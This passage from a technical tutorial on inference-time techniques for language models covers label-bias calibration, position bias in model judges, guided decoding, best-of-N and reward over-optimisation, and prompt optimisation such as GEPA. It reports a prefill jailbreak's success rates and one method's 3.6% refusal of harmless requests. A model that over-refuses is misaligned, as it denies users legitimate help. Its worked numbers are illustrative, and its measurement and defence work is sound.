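The domain phrase for this dataset is "the answer is:". In an example with invented numbers, "puddle" has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.0004 after the phrase alone, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.002 and 0.00001. The question makes "puddle" 10 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely, so the corrected score favors "whirlpool bath", the right answer.

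On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, this score raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Holtzman and colleagues observed that many wrong options in HellaSwag sound strange on their own, and dividing by an option's own probability removes that clue.

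*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted phrases cannot change the answer if their total probability is less than the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the unlisted phrases total 0.1, the first option wins however that 0.1 is reassigned.

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found a bias that calibrating with "N/A" misses because the bias comes from the subject matter of the inputs. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to label tweets as "hate" or "neutral". The model preferred neither label when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets. Their method, domain-context calibration, averages the label probabilities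 over 20 such random texts, each about as long as a typical input, and divides the probabilities for a real input by these averages.

On three sets of tweets, GPT-3 with eight examples scored 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with the random-word correction. Scores are out of 100 and give every label equal weight. With no examples, contextual calibration reduced GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while the random-word correction raised it to 65.9.

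Random words can mislead too, especially when the task is to compare two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, noticed that putting "N/A" in both places makes the texts match, so the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Random words may also seem related by accident. They therefore used the real inputs. Batch calibration takes each label's log-probability and subtracts its average over a batch of $M$ unlabelled inputs:

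$$s_j(x) = \log p_j(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_j(x_i)$$

The predicted label is the one with the highest $s_j$. About ten inputs were enough for a good estimate. Zhou and colleagues compared three of the methods on 13 tasks, using a small and a large version of Google's PaLM 2 with one example per label.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra requests | Small PaLM 2 | Large PaLM 2 |
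|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | Content-free inputs | 3 per prompt | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | Random words from the task's texts | 20 per prompt | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | The real inputs | None | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Most of these tasks involve comparing texts, which puts the first two corrections at a disadvantage. Even so, it is striking that both lowered the small model's average performance.

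### When the correction fails

Batch calibration assumes that the labels are roughly balanced. Suppose three customers all want refunds, and the model gives "refund" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. The average log odds are 2.0, but the third message's log odds are only 0.85. Subtracting the average lowers that message's "refund" probability to 0.24, so the program labels it "replacement". With two labels, batch calibration mislabels at least one input whenever the whole batch has the same correct label, unless all the probabilities are identical, because some inputs must fall below the average. Uneven labels may explain some of the cases where the method lowers accuracy. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, batch calibration lowered the large PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 82.6% to 79.6%.

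A small labelled set with equal numbers of each answer avoids this problem. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, averaged the logprobs over 100 such questions and subtracted the averages from those for new questions. They tested 12 open-weight models, and compared their correction with two earlier ones on Llama 3.1 8B. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in points:

| Test and version of the model | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | Balanced set |
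|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading comprehension, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Social science exam, base | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Social science exam, instruction-tuned | 72.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Instruction tuning had already removed most of the bias, and larger models were usually less biased than smaller ones. These methods probably help today's leading models much less than they helped GPT-3, at least on questions with fixed labels.

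The corrections also don't transfer well. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. By that standard, corrections transferred between prompt formats only 10% of the time and between datasets 22% of the time. The bias therefore has to be estimated again whenever the prompt changes. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this takes a lot of computation if a program picks different examples for every question.

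Open-ended answers are a more basic obstacle because they have no short list of labels to rebalance. Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token of such answers, reasoning that it nearly determined the rest of GPT-3's answer. That held for their short factual answers but is unlikely to hold for an essay. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tried correcting label bias during generation in diffusion language models, which fill in an answer's tokens over several passes instead of from left to right. The correction repaired only 4 of 96 conditions.

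All these methods need answer probabilities, which the leading commercial interfaces mostly no longer return. Users can estimate them by repeating a request and counting the labels, but the estimates are poor when one label almost never appears.

### Unbiased labels and calibrated confidence

"Calibration" has an older meaning in statistics, which concerns confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level:

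$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Zhao and colleagues distinguish their correction, which they compare to zeroing a set of scales, from making a model's confidence match its accuracy. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose half of the shop's messages ask for refunds, and a model picks each label half the time with 99% confidence, but is right only 70% of the time. It has no overall preference for either label, yet it is badly overconfident. Now suppose 70% of messages ask for refunds, and another model ignores the text and gives "refund" a probability of 0.70 every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for sorting messages. Contextual calibration would change its probabilities to 50:50, which would make its confidence less accurate and still leave it unable to sort messages.

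The remedies also differ. Raising the temperature can reduce overconfidence but never changes which label ranks first, while correcting label bias is worthwhile only because it sometimes changes the top label. The corrected probability of 0.61 for "replacement" in the earlier example therefore does not necessarily mean that such answers are right 61% of the time. Checking that requires a set of messages with known answers.

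### Position bias in models used as judges

Developers often ask a model which of two answers is better, and the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. This is another bias that exists before the model considers the content, but customers with text-only access can reduce this one.

Suppose the content of two answers gives A an advantage of $d$ in log odds, and being first is worth $c$. A's log odds are then

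$$d + c \;\text{ when A is first}, \qquad d - c \;\text{ when B is first}$$

The position effect cancels in the average, leaving $d$. A user who sees only verdicts can't compute this average but can still ask in both orders. If the judge always picks the likelier winner, swapping the order changes its verdict exactly when $d$ is smaller in magnitude than $c$. With $d = 0.3$ and $c = 0.5$, A wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second. A common rule is to count a win only if both orders agree and otherwise record a tie, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) did with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

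This rule doubles the number of requests and can discard many verdicts. In *WARP* (2026), it produced ties in 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons. But many of the discarded verdicts are unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known better answer. When they saw each pair in a single order, they were right on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the answers made no difference, but on only 47–51% of those where it changed the verdict.

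*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half for 21 judges. The difference was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, so getting the same verdict again is no evidence that a judge is fair. A low score can also be misleading, because a judge that switches to the first answer on 20% of pairs and to the second on another 20% would score 0. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.008 but had many ties in *WARP*, which used different tasks.

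More recent models still change some verdicts when the order of a pair is reversed. In *mimeo* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question. The judges could also declare a tie, so the agreement expected by chance is not 50%.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such figures exaggerate the damage. They had six small models compare school texts that people had already rated. When judging which text was easier to understand, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the two texts were swapped on 66% of the pairs with the closest human ratings and 96% of those furthest apart. Errors on close pairs do little harm to an overall ranking. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs in that test, yet its ranking matched the human one about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept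 78%. This is reassuring for ranking a varied set of texts, but less so for choosing the best of several similar answers, where nearly every pair is close.

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Among GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts that depended on the order of the texts, 97% favoured the first text when the task was judging readability, but only 3% did when it was judging student essays. *DIAL* (2026) corrects for position by adding a term for it, similar to $c$ above, to a statistical model of many comparisons. The change in direction between tasks suggests that this term needs a separate estimate for each one.

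Position bias also occurs when a judge scores one answer at a time. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges a list describing the scores 1 to 5 and varied the order of the list. Without position bias, a judge would have chosen each position 20% of the time. Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed about 30% of the time on two datasets with human ratings, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Averaging scores over ten orders instead of using one fixed order changed which of four answers ranked first on 15–41% of prompts.

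Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and did not clearly reduce it in any. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the gain, while asking ten times in the same order gave only 8%. Xu and colleagues also changed the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

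## Guiding decoding with a second model or a score

Temperature and truncation depend only on how probable each token is, not on what sort of text it leads to. A second model can estimate that. Suppose a developer wants polite answers and has an estimate, for every possible next token, of the chance that the finished answer will be polite. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each next token in a polite answer:

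$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, a) \;\propto\; P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \; P(a \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

Here $a$ is the wanted attribute, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $y_{\le t}$ includes the new token. The first factor is the model's ordinary probability and the second is the estimate. With the four tokens used earlier and invented estimates, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Model's probability | Chance of a polite answer | Product | After rescaling |
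|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

A falls from first place to third. D is the token most likely to lead to a polite answer, but it only reaches 0.09 because the model rarely uses it at this point. The products add up to 0.29, so a program could get the same distribution by generating complete answers and discarding the 71% that are impolite. For a rarer attribute, it would have to discard nearly all of its answers.

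### Estimating the attribute

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to make this estimate from unfinished text. They cut each complete text off at every possible length and gave every fragment the label of the complete text, so the classifier learns to predict whether the attribute will appear even if nothing in the fragment shows it yet. At each step, the classifier evaluates the 200 most likely next tokens, and the program multiplies these estimates by the language model's probabilities.

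Yang and Klein tested this by having GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model, complete 154 of Shakespeare's couplets. The new line had to keep the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. GPT-2 alone never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE 44%. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE produced "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, so the checker was too narrow. FUDGE can't guarantee an attribute the way a mask guarantees a format, because the classifier may be wrong.

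Running a classifier on every candidate token is slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a small language model trained on labelled texts, which predicts the next token under either label. Suppose the text so far is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the small model gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.04 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text is positive after "wonderful" is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. Two runs of the small model, one for each label, are enough to calculate this probability for every token in the vocabulary.

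The comparison also removes much of the influence of the training data's subject matter. A small model trained on film reviews may give "cinematic" a high probability, but if that probability is the same under both labels, the estimate for the word stays at 0.5. GPT2-XL by itself took 0.060 seconds per token, and 0.095 seconds with GeDi. PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal signals with gradients, took 3.116 seconds.

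Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, replaced the estimate with a difference between two small models, an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

The large model's logits are $z$, the expert's are $z^{+}$ and the anti-expert's are $z^{-}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations of each harmless prompt. An automatic classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts without guidance and 13% with it. The expert alone, trained on non-toxic comments, still produced one for 46%, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the expert and anti-expert. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train an anti-expert that reduced toxicity substantially.

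People saw a smaller difference when they compared single continuations, rating DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. This is consistent with the automatic result, which counts a prompt if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. The human comparison better reflects what a user would notice in a single answer.

### Contrasting models and prompts

A contrast can improve text without any labelled examples. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, observed that small models repeat themselves and lose the thread more often than large ones. They chose tokens by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

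$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log P_{\text{large}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{small}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Used alone, this score can rank nonsense highest. In one example where the right continuation was "1961", the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the small model gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$, so "NetMessage" had the highest score. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model, a cutoff of the same form as min-p. Human judges found the results more coherent than those of top-p sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. The tests had base models continue news, stories and encyclopedia articles, and base models are much more prone to drifting off topic than a modern assistant.

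Classifier-free guidance, which came from image generation, contrasts one model with itself under two prompts. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text:

$$\log P'(y_t) = \log P(y_t \mid \text{without prompt}) + \gamma\,\big[\log P(y_t \mid \text{with prompt}) - \log P(y_t \mid \text{without prompt})\big]$$

followed by rescaling. At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary sampling, and higher values exaggerate whatever the prompt changed. The "without" side can also be a different prompt that the developer wants to move away from.

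An operator can use this to strengthen a system prompt. In the earlier example, the user's request raised the logit of a French word by 3 and the system prompt, "Only respond in English", lowered it by 2, which left French with a probability of 73%. If the "without" side omits only the system prompt, setting $\gamma = 2$ doubles that prompt's effect, so it lowers the logit by 4 instead of 2. The French word's logit is then 1 below the English one's, and its probability falls to 27%.

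At a guidance strength of 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. All the larger LLaMA models also got worse at trivia. Too much guidance also lowered accuracy in step-by-step maths. The method nearly doubles the computation, though Sanchez and colleagues estimate that it improves performance about as much as using a model twice the size.

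### Proxy-tuning

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), the contrast stands in for fine-tuning. A developer fine-tunes a small model, measures how this changed its logits, and adds the change to those of a large model:

$$P'(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{large}} + z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

This is the DExperts formula with $\alpha = 1$. If tuning the small model lowered token A's logit by 1 and raised token B's by 1, the large model's logit for A would fall from 2 to 1 and its logit for B would rise from 1 to 2, making B more likely than A.

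They steered the base version of Llama-2-70B with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of the same family. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, proxy-tuned | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School maths | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
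| Misleading questions, open answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned large models, but the small tuned model alone closed about three-quarters of it. Comparing the second and third columns is fairer, and shows that the large model adds 3 to 9 points on every test but the last. In maths, proxy-tuning still fell almost 20 points short of tuning the large model directly.

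Results on programming were weaker still. A small model specialised in code solved 53.6% of one set of problems by itself, but the 70B model steered by it solved only 50.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger general model adds little once the small one has specialised. However, the proxy-tuned model did better than the directly tuned one when giving open-ended answers to misleading questions, mostly because its answers were more truthful. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may damage some knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact.

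They also tried GPT-3.5, a closed model whose interface returned only the top five logprobs. This limited them to multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. Guiding GPT-3.5 with a small model they had trained on articles retrieved for those same questions raised its accuracy on recent news from 54.2% to 56.5%.

The methods so far all work on logits, so they need more than text from the main model:

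| Method | What supplies the adjustment | Access to the main model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Classifier of unfinished texts | Logits of the top 200 tokens | One classifier check per candidate token |
| GeDi | One small model under two labels | Full logits | About 60% more time per token |
| DExperts | Two small models | Top tokens' logits; 100 sufficed for GPT-3 | Two small-model runs per token |
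| Contrastive decoding | A small model of the same family | Logprobs of the plausible tokens | One small-model run per token |
| Classifier-free guidance | The same model with another prompt | Full logits under both prompts | Nearly double |
| Proxy-tuning | A small model before and after tuning | Full logits | 2.4 times the running time at 13B, 1.5 times at 70B |

The second model normally has to divide text into the same tokens as the main one. Proxy-tuning's slowdown comes mostly from running three models one after another. Running them in parallel on separate processors nearly removes the delay, but takes more hardware.

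### Guidance by reward

Many goals are matters of degree, such as how helpful an answer is. A reward model, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each answer a number $r(x, y)$. Developers usually train language models to earn a high reward without moving too far from their original behaviour. If $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away, the ideal result is

$$P^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

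A decoding method could in principle produce this distribution with frozen weights. This is difficult because the reward applies to a finished answer, but the program has to choose each token before the answer is finished.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a scorer to predict the average final reward if the frozen model continued from a given point. They call this prediction the value $V$ and multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$. Suppose a polite answer earns 1 and any other answer 0, and tokens A, B, C and D have values of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 2$, A and B each have a probability of 0.36. With $\lambda = 5$, D rises to 0.28, although the model gave it only 0.03. A large $\lambda$ therefore makes the output depend heavily on the scorer's accuracy on unusual text.

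The scorer can also choose among blocks of text. The program generates several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. When the goal was to make answers longer, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers. In the main tests of helpfulness and summaries, choosing among blocks did worse. This may be partly because the scorers picked the answer people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them. But when the same scorer guided a different base model, choosing among blocks did about as well on helpfulness as choosing among complete answers.

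Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, changed the reward model instead, so that its score is a sum over tokens:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log P_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $P_r$ is a language model trained to give preferred answers higher total log-probabilities than rejected ones. Generating the next token then takes only one run of each model, and the token's probability is proportional to $P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \, P_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$. They proved that this form loses no generality, because any reward becomes a log-probability after subtracting a constant that depends only on the prompt.

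With GPT-4 as the judge, GenARM won 48% of comparisons against a model trained directly on the same preferences and lost 45%. ARGS, an earlier method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, won 24% and lost 71%. Ordinary reward models are trained only on complete answers, so their scores for unfinished text are unreliable. Guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter GenARM model recovered more than 70% of the benefit of training the larger model on preferences.

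Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness let a developer change the balance between the two qualities without retraining anything. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate models with a single one that adjusts to the chosen balance, and *UniARM* (2026) extends this approach.

### Best-of-N and majority voting

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N complete answers, needs no logits. The score might come from a reward model, a judge or a set of software tests.

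The distance this moves the output from ordinary sampling has a simple upper bound. Rank all possible answers by score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's ordinary output that scores below a given answer. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N it has density $N u^{N-1}$, because any of the N samples could win and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The usual measure of distance, KL divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the returned answers have become:

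$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The returned answers are typically about six times as likely as under ordinary sampling. Going from 16 samples to 64 takes four times as much computation and adds only 1.3 nats.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula gives only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that no two samples are the same. For example, if a model answers "yes" half the time and the score favours "yes", best-of-16 returns "yes" almost always. The probability of "yes" has only doubled, so the distance is 0.69 nats.

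Best-of-N also can't return an answer that the model never produces. If 1% of answers are good, 16 samples include a good one only 15% of the time.

Majority voting needs no score. The program samples several lines of reasoning, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. Wang and colleagues introduced this for language models in 2022 as self-consistency. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote among 15 independent samples is right 79% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 21% of the time. Voting has the same weakness as a low temperature, except that it favours the most likely conclusion rather than the most likely wording. It also works only when answers are short enough to count as identical, so it doesn't work for essays.

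### When the score rises and quality falls

A larger N gives the program more chances to find a good answer, but also to find one whose score is too high. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scores equal to their quality. The other 1% are worthless but get a score of 2.

| N | Bound on distance (nats) | Average score | Worthless answers returned | Average quality |
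|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.10 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.47 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.92 | 92% | 0.08 |

As the number of samples N grows, the score keeps improving, but quality peaks at around N = 10 and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. A developer who watched only the score would conclude that 256 samples was best.

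Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how much damage an imperfect score must do. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its average squared error on the model's ordinary answers, and let $C$ measure how rarely the model produces the answers one would ideally want. If there is one ideal answer and the model gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. They proved that for any selection method there are cases where the loss in quality is at least

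$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C = 100$ and a typical error of 0.1, this is 0.25. More samples cannot remove the loss, but a better reward model or a better base model can reduce it. Best-of-N can come close to the best possible result if N is well chosen and the base model covers good answers thoroughly, but it eventually gets worse as N grows.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises large increases in any answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Under this penalty, the ideal method multiplies each answer's ordinary probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 in the invented example, 11% of returned answers would be worthless and average quality would be 0.74. That is worse than best-of-16, but it would stay the same however many samples the program drew, instead of collapsing. When Huang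 and colleagues tested both methods on school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while their method's did not fall.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under common conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who finds a peak therefore needn't look for another at a higher N. They call the theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, but it also allows quality to keep rising.

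They also describe gentler ways to select an answer. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, so an overrated answer isn't always chosen. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and comes very close to the ideal distribution $P^*$ with only one setting to tune. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the best setting for each method, but it needs a set of answers whose true quality the developer knows, as well as their scores. A developer with such a set can also test a few values of N directly.

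### Costs and results in 2026

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) introduces GGRO, a method that tries to improve the candidates instead of drawing more of them. GGRO intervenes only where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread. At those points, it uses the reward model's gradients to find a token that should raise the score, inserts it and lets the model continue. After a few attempts, it keeps the highest-scoring segment.

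They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model of the same size. The attack in the table prefills the beginning of a harmful answer. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions. CARDS generates and scores an answer segment by segment.

| Method | Successful attacks | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes per 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 54.0% | 44.1% | – |
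| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 50.3% | 528 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 |

GGRO's clearest advantage is against the attack, where good answers are rare and extra samples help less. But it refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the attack success rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

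As the computing budget grew, best-of-N's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. GGRO's accuracy kept rising, but Lin and Zhang tried at most 8 refinement steps, compared with up to 48 samples for best-of-N. GGRO could well start to over-optimise with more steps.

The running times are harder to generalise than the accuracies. In Lin and Zhang's test on short chat answers, CARDS took less than half as long as ARGS. When Xu and colleagues timed the same two methods on answers of similar length, CARDS took 11 times as long as ARGS, so evidently the implementation and settings can matter more than the method. The compute for best-of-N is easier to predict, because it generates N times as many output tokens as a single answer and then scores the samples, which can be generated in parallel. A customer of a closed reasoning model also pays for the hidden reasoning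 in every sample, so best-of-16 costs roughly 16 times as much as a single answer.

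## Automatic search for prompts in ordinary language

Prompt optimisation, the search for a better prompt, uses extra computation in advance, whereas best-of-N uses it on every answer. Once the search is done, each answer takes about as much computation as before, apart from any extra tokens in the prompt. The search needs only text from the model it is meant to improve, so it also works on closed models.

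### The common loop

Most methods repeat the same steps. A program runs a prompt on examples with known answers and scores the results. A language model then writes a new version of the prompt, usually after reading some of those results. The program tests the new version, decides whether to keep it and starts again. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) writes one round as

$$p_{t+1} = \Pi\big[\,p_t \oplus \rho(p_t, \phi_t)\,\big]$$

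Here $p_t$ is the current prompt and $\phi_t$ is the feedback from running it. The function $\rho$ proposes a change, $\oplus$ applies it, and $\Pi$ accepts or rejects the result. The goal is the highest average score $R$ on the inputs $x$ that the prompt will meet in use:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[R(p, x)\big]$$

The program can only estimate this average from the examples it has, so researchers usually divide them into three sets. The language model reads the training examples when it writes a revision. The program uses the validation examples to choose the best prompt. Researchers keep the test examples out of the search and use them to measure how well the chosen prompt performs. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found that test accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser could read the test examples and 73.4% when it couldn't.

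Testing prompts takes far more requests to a model than writing them. *APEX* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that revising a prompt often takes fewer than three requests, while choosing among candidates frequently takes hundreds. Scoring often accounts for more than 90% of the total cost.

### How the proposals differ

The best-known methods differ mainly in the input they give the model that proposes new prompts. The table follows the short accounts in *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) and *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026). The last column applies each method to the online shop that sorts customer messages.

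| Method | What the proposing model reads | What it might do for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| APE | Solved examples | Guess an instruction that would produce these labels |
| OPRO | Earlier prompts with their scores | Write a prompt that should beat the 71% of the best one so far |
| ProTeGi | The current prompt and examples it got wrong | Criticise the prompt for not covering customers who reject a refund, then edit it |
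| EvoPrompt | Existing prompts | Combine the good parts of two prompts (crossover) or reword one (mutation) |
| MIPROv2 | Information about the task and the program | Write a varied set of instructions, to be paired with solved messages |

APE gets no information about mistakes. OPRO's model is told that one prompt scored 71% and another 64%, but not why. ProTeGi supplies a reason in words, called a "textual gradient" because, like a gradient in training, it indicates a direction for the next change, although no calculus is involved. ProTeGi keeps several good prompts at once and tests the promising ones on more examples. TextGrad extends written criticism to systems that make several model calls.

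MIPROv2 changes the instruction and the solved examples together. It first collects examples that the model answers correctly. Ten candidate instructions and ten sets of examples would give 100 combinations, too many to test thoroughly. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimisation to predict, from the scores so far, which untested combinations are worth trying.

### GEPA step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with an evolutionary search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may contain several prompts, such as one that writes a search query and another that answers from the results. It works like this:

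1. Divide the available examples into a feedback set and a validation set. Score the starting prompt on every validation example.
2. Pick a parent from the pool of accepted prompts.
3. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text the scorer produces, such as a compiler's error messages.
4. Give this record and the current prompt to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a revision. If the system has several prompts, revise them in rotation.
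5. Run the revision on the same batch and discard it unless the score has risen.
6. Add a successful revision to the pool and score it on every validation example.
7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then output the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The rule for picking a parent is the "Pareto" part. GEPA finds which prompts have the top score on each validation example. It drops any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks at random among the rest, in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score. Here is an invented pool of three prompts and five validation messages, where 1 means a correct label:

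| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

B and C have the same average, but only B solves a message that A gets wrong, so B may contain an idea worth developing. A search that always revised the best prompt would never return to B. In a comparison on four tasks, always revising the best prompt raised the average score from 48.8% to 54.9%. GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3%.

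Now suppose GEPA picks a parent that reads "Classify the message as refund, replacement or delivery. Answer with one word." The batch contains three invented messages:

| Message | Right label | Parent | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shade is cracked. Please don't just send my money back, I need a lamp." | replacement | refund | replacement |
| "Where is my parcel? If it's lost, I'll want my money back." | delivery | refund | delivery |
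| "The kettle leaks and I'd like my money back." | refund | refund | refund |

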